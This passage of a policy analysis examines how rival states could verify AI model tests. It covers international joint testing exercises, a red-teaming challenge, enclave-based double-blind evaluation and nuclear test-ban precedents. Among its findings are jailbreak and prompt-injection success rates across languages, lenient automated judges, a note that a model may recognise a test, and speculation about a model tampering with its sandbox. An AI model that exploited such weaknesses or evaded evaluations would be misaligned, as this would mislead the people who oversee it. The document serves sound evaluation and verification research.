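| Leads | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), UK (hacking) |
| Other named participants | None | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United States | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
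| Main models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Identified only by letters: one closed, the rest open-weight |
| Questions | Three public benchmarks | Public sets in translation, and an internal French set on hacking | Mostly public sets, and ten new tasks from Kenya |
| Who ran the models | The three leads | Singapore and the UK; Australia and Japan also ran tests in one language each | Singapore, the UK, the EU and Australia; France and South Korea ran variations |
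| Who scored the answers | Software | A language model, then human annotators | Two language models and human annotators |

(The last row leaves out the hacking tests, where a program can check whether the model has found the right answer.)

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, their first scores differed by more than five percentage points. The three teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's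 score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to 96.4 for the United States and 94.8 for the UK. The set-up had therefore caused roughly six in ten of the errors in Singapore's first run.

The institutes' scores also differed on the second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, although none of them had made a mistake. In this test, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which the passage doesn't answer. The institutes reported an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answer that is correct) and recall (the share of the correct answer that the model gives). The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The other two gave only basic instructions, though Singapore added four worked examples. The United States scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3, with margins of error below half a point for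 the American and British scores.

If a treaty had capped this score at 80, the model would have exceeded the cap in the American test but not in the other two. The parties would have to agree in advance how much effort each tester may put into getting a high score, or count the highest honestly obtained score, which makes more sense for a cap.

The pilot's participants suggested pre-registration, which means settling the method before testing. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats this as best practice. Evaluators would write down, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they begin work on the model. Between rivals, this would also prevent either side from changing its method after seeing an unwelcome score.

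### Ten languages and an automated judge

The multilingual exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Members translated all or part of this set into nine languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and native speakers at the institutes checked its judgments.

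Human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average, and the other's 73.7 per cent. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's own run, 63.7 per cent of jailbreaks worked on one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3 per cent in English.

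The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

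The Japanese annotators rejected 81 of 400 answers from one model, while the judge rejected only 41. For the other model, the annotators rejected 30 of 400 and the judge 11. The judge never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted, so all its mistakes about harm made the models look safer. Most disagreements between the judge and the Japanese annotators were less serious, though, because they were about whether an acceptable answer counted as a refusal.

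The human scores also had weaknesses. Annotators could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had rated it. Only one person annotated the Telugu answers, and Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. The Canadian institute scored answers in Hong Kong Cantonese according to Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright, so a question about copying "The Waste Land" no longer tested whether a model would infringe copyright. Rival states would have to agree whose law applies before scoring such questions, and they would probably find that harder than Canada and Singapore did.

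### Agents and broken tasks

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, and it passed if it refused. Others were harmless but led it to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, which it had to ignore. A third group was harmless but vague, so the agent could mishandle the tasks, for instance by sending private data to the wrong person. The larger, closed model passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 14 to 35 per cent.

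This time the organisers kept the automated verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. The annotators disagreed with the automated judges more often than before, in 15 to 36 per cent of cases for one judge and 23 to 41 per cent for the other. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23 and 28 per cent. Both judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task. They sometimes got the purpose of a task wrong, for example by rating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They also tended to pass an agent that started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question, which the annotators counted as a failure. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin both were stricter.

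Even the human scores are hard to interpret. In Farsi, agents often could not operate the translated tools, so they started harmful tasks but did not finish them. The Canadian institute expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. The report also contains two English pass rates for the closed model, 57 per cent in Canada's chapter and 60 per cent in France's, perhaps because one team left out cases that annotators could not classify.

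For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks from two public benchmarks, giving each model ten attempts at each task. Many failures had little to do with the models. On one of the benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of trouble with the test machine in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. One task required a file that the test machine could not download, and each model failed all ten attempts. The instructions for another task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

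In the detailed analysis, model E did worse when the testers raised the temperature setting, which controls randomness, and model F hardly changed. The list of key findings also contains an error, because it swaps these two results, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. Outsiders can notice it only because the institutes published the full analysis.

Under a treaty, most of these faults would favour the tested state, because broken tasks and programs that misread answers lower capability scores, and lenient judges raise safety scores. The institutes looked for such faults to improve their methods, but a state that benefited from one would have no reason to point it out.

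### Who could see the questions

Nearly all the questions were public, so the exercises did not keep them secret from developers or other members. After the multilingual exercise, the institutes posted their translated prompts in a public code repository.

The main exception was a set of about 13,000 prompts on hacking that France had developed for internal use. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the UK ran the whole set ten times on Mistral Large in the February 2025 exercise, so France trusted another government with its questions. Because the model's weights are public, the UK could have run the test without sending anything to Mistral. The network's summary omits the scores for this set, how the UK protected the questions, and which other members saw them.

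Kenya's ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation were also new, so no model could have been trained on them. But other members soon saw them. Singapore ran the tasks, and others translated them and annotated the results. The report on the agent exercise lists 70 contributors, many of whom would have had reason to read the tasks.

Tasks in the agent exercise could also have leaked in less obvious ways. One of the two judges was a closed model, and a judge has to read the task and the agent's whole transcript. Unless the institutes had a special arrangement with the judge's developer, every task went to a company's servers for scoring, even when the model under test was open-weight. Canada also used Microsoft's translation software to produce its first drafts in Farsi. This didn't matter for public questions, but to keep questions secret, the test holder would need a judge that runs on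 its own isolated machine and translators it trusts.

The network has begun to discuss such precautions. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting describes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish their purpose and methods but withhold data sets on hacking or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the three exercises, only the French prompts provided experience of sharing a secret test among several governments.

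### Designing a test and controlling the means to run it

Adan and colleagues studied who did what in the exercises. They distinguish design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and access to models that a test needs. A government can therefore have a large part in writing a test and still be unable to run it. They also divide design authority into setting a test's rules and contributing tasks or translations within someone else's rules.

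From published reports they compiled 29 records, one for each of the ten institutes in each exercise, except that the United States has none for the third because it did not take part. The table counts the exercises in which each institute had a given role:

| Institutes | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models | Any recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
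| Japan, United States (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's part in the design grew between the second exercise and the third, when it wrote its ten tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them under Singapore's own rules. Canada's record looks similar although it is a rich country, so a lack of money can't fully explain the lack of documented runs.

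Adan and colleagues caution that a model run listed as "not documented" may still have taken place, since the label means only that the reports don't mention one. The reports may also describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, and they can't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models or preferred to specialise in languages. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was responsible for Kiswahili, but Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages, and India has no institute in the network. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to catch the judges' errors had the least control over the tools, but they do not claim that this caused the errors.

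They recommend, for fairness and independence, that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the test. Rivals would also need direct access to check the results, because a state that writes half the questions but never runs the model has to trust the other side's account of the answers. Members without access accepted this in the friendly exercises. The leads did share logs, and most of the models were open-weight, so a doubtful member with enough computers could have repeated much of the work. With a rival's closed model, a state could do this only if the owner granted access.

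The United States is not listed as a participant in the agent exercise, and UK AISI's summary gives no reason. The exercise still used American work, since the hacking tests included CAISI's version of one benchmark. The United States remains a member of the network. CAISI hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025 and stated in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

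### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Singapore has also organised testing with Chinese participants, though on a much smaller scale. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), published by IMDA, the government agency that regulates media and communications in Singapore, describes an event for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, including China and India, took part. The Chinese partner was Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Japan's AI Safety Institute was also a partner, and the French and South Korean institutes sent observers.

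In seven challenges, participants tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, using English and regional languages. They scored at least one point each time they obtained a hidden string called a flag. In one case, a participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract an app's data in English, while one simple question in Khmer worked immediately. The same prompt could also fail once and succeed the next time.

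The organisers held secrets that the participants had to discover, and people from China and from American allies worked under the same rules in a third country. That experience is useful, but the stakes were low because Concordia AI is not a government body, the apps were built for the event, and no state let another examine a model it wanted to protect. Such contests could help specialists from rival countries get used to working together before their governments try anything more sensitive.

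### Analysis: what would change between rivals

The exercises are decent evidence that the institutes can make their methods comparable when they want to. For the hacking tests of February 2025, members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the same software. They reported that this saved much of the time they had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

No participant in these exercises had a reason to cheat. Most of the models' weights were already public, and a bad score had no legal consequences. In the second and third exercises, the network also did not disclose which model had received which score. A treaty would need nearly the opposite arrangement, with secret questions and a result for a named model.

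Rivals would also interpret disagreements differently than allies do. When Singapore's arithmetic score came out low, its partners assumed there was a bug and helped find it. If a Chinese and an American team tested the same model and got scores nine points apart, as the British and American teams did on SQuAD 2.0, each might suspect the other of manipulating the test. They could be wrong, since the British and American teams were allies with nothing to hide. But because such a gap can arise innocently, a state that had manipulated its score by nine points could plausibly blame a difference in prompts.

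Some of the network's methods could still work for rival states. Before their joint team used any secret questions, both sides could run a public test on an open-weight model, exchange all their logs and correct their software until the scores agreed. They would then freeze the software and the rules for prompting. This procedure would have caught the fault in Singapore's arithmetic test without exposing anything secret.

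It would not have caught the wrong file name, because that mistake was in a single task. To find such errors in a secret test, somebody has to read the transcripts of failed attempts, which contain the questions and may reveal a good deal about the model. The allied institutes could share these transcripts with each other. Rivals would need a way to check the test without sharing them. That problem is closer to the one in a pilot that Singapore's institute joined, which ran a Google model inside a secure enclave.

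## The double-blind test of a Google model

Singapore's institute joined this pilot in 2026, but the method goes back to a much smaller trial in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data its owners keep secret, wanted to find out whether two organisations could run a test together without either seeing what the other supplied. Staff from Anthropic and UK AISI took part. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that both sides used stand-ins. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a biology data set called CAMEL-bio.

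Each side also made a mock version of its material, with invented content in the same format, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the original. Both sides read and approved the program, which then ran in a secure enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. About 96 per cent of that time was spent agreeing what to run, while moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which the owner of a leading model would be unlikely to allow.

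### The pilot of August 2026

In the second attempt, both the model weights and the test prompts were really secret. Google provided Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights it has never published. AVERI, a non-profit that wants to establish independent auditing of AI companies, ran one test with prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

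AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark of how models respond to dangerous requests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. For the pilot, AVERI drew on a reserve set that no model had processed. According to Trask and colleagues, these prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who wrote the prompts had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even with the working groups that had defined the hazards. Trask and colleagues do not give the number of prompts.

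| | Trial of 2024 | Pilot of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, weights secret |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, already public | Unused AILuminate prompts; private prompts from Singapore |
| Who held the questions | UK AISI | AVERI and MLCommons; Singapore's institute |
| Who ran the model | An enclave on Microsoft's cloud | An enclave on Google's cloud |
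| Who checked the enclave | Services run by Microsoft and Nvidia | Services run by Google |
| Who saw the results | The researcher who started the run | AVERI, which gave Google a confidential report on its test |

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and that its report to Google contained qualitative findings and a few numbers. Nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method works well enough to run, but not how Gemini behaved. The participants' label for the model, "frontier-class", is generous, because Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest of the 2.5 family and it had been on general release for over a year.

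The evidence comes almost entirely from people who took part in the test. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who is also at OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that Google was an early funder of PySyft, the software that coordinated the test. AVERI took no payment for the work, but it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers. These ties are a reason to look closely at the mechanism, which outsiders can at least examine through its written description.

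### How an enclave keeps a secret

People who rent a computer from a cloud company normally have to trust the company not to read their data and to run the program they sent. An enclave reduces the need for both kinds of trust.

At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The chip uses this key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures, but only the chip can produce them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' public keys so that anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses for certificates, a signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

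Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key for encrypting its memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The cloud company's software can read only scrambled data in that memory. A language model does most of its arithmetic on a separate graphics processor, or GPU, which also needs protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the machine encrypts the connection between the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases the keys only after both have passed a check of their software.

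Encryption would not protect AVERI's prompts if a program inside the enclave sent them to Google, so AVERI also has to know which software is running. As the machine starts up, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Measuring a layer means computing its hash, a short string that changes completely if anything in the file changes. The chip signs the resulting list of hashes to produce the attestation. The enclave also creates a fresh pair of keys and puts the public one in the attestation, which lets AVERI encrypt its prompts so that only that enclave can decrypt them.

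A hash is useful only if someone can match it to specific software. To make this possible, developers publish the source code and make the builds reproducible, so anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. AVERI could rebuild the software itself or rely on someone it trusts to do so. If the software has been substituted, even one honest rebuilder can expose this by getting a different hash.

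Before sending any secrets, each side checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares every hash with the expected value. It also sends the enclave a random number that has to appear in the signed reply, so that a dishonest operator can't replay an old attestation.

The lowest layer, the processor's firmware, remains closed, so customers have to trust the manufacturer's account of it. Trask and colleagues argue that customers trust the manufacturer anyway, because its certificates back the signatures, and that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't use it to target one of them. That is reasonable for a company, but a state might worry that its rival knew of a flaw in everybody's firmware.

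### Two parties with secrets

The enclave described so far protects one customer from the cloud company, but in a double-blind test, two customers also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short, open program that compares two numbers, use the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances. The program outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

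The millionaires are safe because both can read the whole program. But Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the test measures. If AVERI approved code it could not read, that code might copy AVERI's prompts out of the enclave.

The design lets each side black out parts of its code but restricts what the hidden parts can do. Even a secret model architecture consists of elementary operations found in public programming libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. These operations do not send anything over a network. An OpenMined program called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, the allowlist, so AVERI doesn't need to know which of them Google used or in what order.

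A complete test goes as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it no special access, except that it can switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions.
4. Google uploads the weights and its code, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and its own code.
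5. Each side reads the other's redacted code, along with the confirmation that the hidden parts keep to the allowlist, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test only after both approvals, sends the results to whomever the two sides chose in advance, and shuts down.

The off switch would matter more under a treaty, because a state that hosted the enclave and expected a bad result could stop the test and blame a technical fault. The parties would therefore need a rule that an interrupted test either counts as a failure or must restart with new questions.

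A more serious weakness is that an allowlist limits where data can go but not what the hidden code calculates. A weakened version of Gemini would pass the check just as easily, because it also consists of additions and multiplications. Nothing in the six steps shows that the weights in the enclave match the version customers use. AVERI could look for a substitution by running public practice prompts both in the enclave and through Google's ordinary service, since the results should be about the same. This would not work for a model that a company keeps for its own staff, because there is no public service to compare it with.

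### Where the pilot fell short of the design

The pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and a processor with TDX, Intel's version of enclave protection. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at under 5 per cent, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure themselves. As in 2024, the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

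Leading models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as their next step. Nvidia's newer systems can already encrypt the connections between GPUs. However, Trask and colleagues warn in their 2024 account that the timing of messages in a large cluster could leak information about the model even if nobody can read the messages.

Trask and colleagues also admit to three gaps in security. First, running Gemini using only operations from public libraries would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's own code remained. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither inspect all of this code nor rely on the allowlist to restrain it. Second, Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated its build process, but each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce a build and get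 the same hash. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

AVERI thus still depended on Google's honesty at several points where the design was supposed to make that unnecessary. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The evidence supports only the weaker claim that Google could not have seen the prompts without deliberately cheating. The test still protected the prompts better than sending them to a company's ordinary server would have.

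Trask and colleagues seem too optimistic in speculating that, if an advanced model tampered with its weights or its sandbox during a future hacking test, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. An ordinary attestation describes the software that the machine loaded at the start. To detect later changes, the enclave would have to keep measuring itself while the test ran.

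### An enclave between rival states

Isaac and colleagues see cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies as the natural uses for the method. Singapore's part in the pilot is already an example of a government testing a foreign company's closed model with secret questions. But Singapore has good relations with the United States and no treaty to enforce. A Chinese institute in the same position would have to consider who supplied each part:

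| Part | Supplier in the pilot | What a dishonest supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor and its certificates | Intel | Vouch for a false attestation |
| GPU and its certificates | Nvidia | Vouch for a GPU with its protection switched off |
| Building and machine | Google | Tamper with the hardware |
| Operating system and verification service | Google | Hide a way out in a build, or approve the wrong software |
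| Code that runs the model | Google | Copy the prompts using the uninspected parts |
| Software for approving code | OpenMined | Leave a flaw in the approval process |

All the suppliers are American. OpenMined's software is open source, so Chinese engineers could read it, but OpenMined also has an agreement to run evaluations with NIST, CAISI's parent body, and that would not help win Beijing's trust. Trask and colleagues base their case on the assumption that a cloud company and a chip maker are unlikely to conspire against a customer, but a government could order both companies to do so and to keep it secret.

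The cloud company may be able to recover the data without the chip maker's help. SecurityWeek reports that in 2025 researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine could extract secret keys from several kinds of enclave, including Intel's TDX, which the pilot used. The attacker could also get around the protection on Nvidia's GPUs and run AI programs without it. This undermines the claim by Trask and colleagues that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory.

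Intel and AMD both treat such attacks as outside the scope of their products' protection, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix would require hardware changes, but that machines in closely guarded data centres are much harder to attack. Newer research designs often don't address the problem either. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about a model on the same kinds of chip, assumes that the GPU is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks.

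*Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a standard attestation gives no evidence of whether the machine is somewhere that prevents physical attacks. It proposes that the cloud company add a second signature to prove that the machine belongs to it, and relies on the company's reputation to keep it from attacking its own hardware. It is fair to assume Google wouldn't do so over a few safety prompts, but much less safe to assume this of a state that believes its security depends on the result.

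Suppose a Chinese institute wants to test an American company's model with secret questions. If the machine running the test is in the United States, American officials could reach it and try to read the questions or forge an attestation for a weaker model. If the machine is in China, the company has to send its weights to a building that Chinese officials control, where they could be stolen. The company's risk is worse than the institute's, because the institute can write new questions but the company can't get stolen weights back. The company would therefore almost certainly insist on keeping the machine in the United States, and the institute would have to allow for the chance that its questions had leaked and that the attestation was false. Using Chinese chips in China would only reverse the roles.

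In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) similarly thinks the 2024 trial's approach is ready for wide use with commercial models, but warns that nobody designed the technology to withstand the great powers and that it might be "foolhardy" to bet against them. For state secrets, Harack would combine cryptographic commitments with a data centre that both sides oversee.

### Commitments to the test

A commitment fixes the contents of a file before anyone else may read it. Let T be the test file, r a long random number and H a hash function, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Before the test, the test holder publishes

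c = H(r ‖ T),

where ‖ means that one follows the other. After the test, it reveals r and T, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with c. The test holder can't have swapped the questions, because a different file would give a different hash. The random number matters because without it, somebody who had guessed or stolen a version of the file could confirm this by hashing it.

If the test holder has published only a single hash of the file, it has to reveal the whole file to prove what it contained. To reveal only a few questions, as inspectors of an NSA test might want, the holder can use a Merkle tree. It hashes each question with its own random number, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. In a test of 128 questions, the holder can then prove that one question belongs to the set by revealing that question, its random number and seven other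 hashes, none of which exposes another question.

Commitments need no special chips and cost almost nothing, but they prove only that a file has not changed. They can't show that nobody leaked it before the test. A dishonest test holder could also publish commitments to ten different tests and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result, so the parties would have to allow only one commitment for each round of testing.

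In *Hashmarks* (2023), Paul Bricman proposed hashing the answers to tests on subjects such as bioterrorism, where publishing the answer key would be dangerous. The test holder publishes the questions in readable form but only the hashes of the correct answers. Anyone can then run the test on their own model, hash its answers and count the matches, without sending the model anywhere or receiving the answer key.

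The weakness of this method is that an attacker can hash one candidate answer after another until one matches, which takes at most four attempts for a question with four options. A deliberately slow hash function helps against amateurs. If each attempt takes a second and there are ten million plausible answers, one processor needs up to 116 days for a question, but a state with 1,000 processors needs less than three hours. An attacker could shorten the search by using a capable language model to put the most likely answers first. The method is safest when the answer is a long random string, like the hidden flags in Singapore's red-teaming challenge.

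Hashmarks would do little to enforce a treaty. The questions are public, so a state could train its model to fail them without knowing the answers, and its weapons scientists could probably supply most of the answers anyway. The method is better suited to an honest developer who wants to check a model for dangerous knowledge without having that knowledge.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information it depends on. In an AI test, the model's owner would first publish a commitment to the weights W, c_W = H(r ‖ W). It would then prove that it knows a W and an r that fit c_W, and that a model with those weights scores s on the test T. The other side would learn the score and nothing else about the weights. Unlike an attestation, the proof relies on mathematics, so a state would not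 have to trust Intel, Nvidia or whoever owns the building.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists zero-knowledge proofs, along with enclaves, among the techniques that OpenMined draws on. Zero-knowledge proofs were also a topic at a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on AI verification, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The main obstacle to using them for large models is the amount of computation, because proving a calculation takes far more computation than doing it. A model with a trillion active weights performs about two trillion operations for each token it produces, and the proof has to account for all of them.

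A zero-knowledge proof by itself hides the model's weights from the tester, but it does not hide the test from the model's owner, who needs the questions to construct the proof.

The order of events can make up for some of this. If the owner has to publish c_W before the tester reveals the questions, it can't then train the model on them, because the changed weights would not match the commitment. The tester can use the questions only once, which is a serious but tolerable loss if they contain no secrets of their own, but would be unacceptable for a hacking test built on software flaws that only the NSA knows about. A state under a cap could also commit to a weakened model from the start, in which case the proof would be correct but apply to the wrong model.

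### Validity and access to the inside of the model

At best, these methods establish that a particular model was given a particular set of questions and received a particular score. They would work equally well on a test full of broken tasks. If the two in five FrontierMath problems that had faults had been run in an enclave, with a commitment beforehand and a zero-knowledge proof afterwards, the score would have been just as wrong and the faults harder to find.

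AILuminate illustrates the difference between a secure test and a valid one. MLCommons warns that a good result means only that the benchmark found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts rather than real users wrote the prompts, and the results can differ considerably from a model's actual behaviour. The enclave did not remove these limitations, because it hid the prompts only from Google. Gemini still had to process them and may well have recognised them as a test.

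To find out whether a model is hiding an ability, evaluators want to look at its internal activity while it answers. The 2026 proposal *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a way to allow this without giving them the weights. The model would run in an enclave, and evaluators would get measurements of its internal computations through a standard interface. A controlled exit would limit how much information could leave the enclave, and the model's owner could choose among three arrangements that distribute trust differently. The proposal describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface has yet to be built and tested.

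Limiting how much information an evaluator can take out protects some secrets better than others. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, so an evaluator who could take out one gigabyte per test would need a thousand tests to copy it. But a description of the model's architecture might fit on a page. The owner would therefore have to control which measurements leave the enclave as well as how many, and a state with something to hide could use that control to block the measurements that would reveal it.

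Even full measurements would need interpretation. A classifier that detects abilities researchers have deliberately suppressed may miss those that a rival state has hidden in another way. The further training that Larsen and colleagues suggest would be a more direct check, but evaluators would need to be able to change the weights inside the enclave, and the owner would have to agree to this.

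## Arms-control inspections as precedents

American companies and organisations supplied all the machinery in the Google pilot, so a rival state would have had to take most of it on trust. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem during the Cold War, when each wanted to measure the other's weapons on the other's territory but neither would let in an instrument it could not examine. The procedures they worked out, and later ones for chemical weapons and for Iraq, are the best evidence of how states come to accept measurements they do not control.

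### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were keeping to it, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990, and from 1981 American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace the accusations to a decision about calibration. The US Air Force estimated the size, or yield, of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached stations outside the country. It used a formula of the form

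M = A + B log q + bias correction,

where M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants derived from past tests, mainly in Nevada. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet sites does not, so the same bomb looks bigger when it explodes in Kazakhstan. An American explosion of 80 kilotons in Alaska in 1965 came out at 300 on the Nevada formula. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, so as not to underestimate any Soviet test. Explosions near the limit then looked like violations.

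Officials also misstated what the remaining uncertainty meant. The method was uncertain by a factor of two, so 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600, so a state could not count on the error to hide a violation. Random errors in an AI test would deter cheating in the same way, but they would not deter sandbagging, because the state chooses the direction of the error.

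President Reagan wanted to replace the seismic method with one called CORRTEX, but Moscow preferred seismic measurements. For CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into a second hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and a recorder measures how fast the cable gets shorter. This gives the speed of the shock wave, from which the yield is calculated. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on real explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each side also gave the other detailed data on five of its past large tests. The Soviet Union had never provided such data before, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited* reports.

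The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Teams from both countries measured each one on site. In Nevada, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. TASS also said that the method the United States preferred had shown an American violation. Neither government treated the result as a violation. CORRTEX had a claimed margin of error of 30 per cent, so the two readings were compatible. For the Soviet explosion, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, calculated 118 kilotons from four seismic stations within 750 kilometres. The American government refused to publish the Soviet yield, although van der Vink and Paine cite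 evidence that Moscow had no objection.

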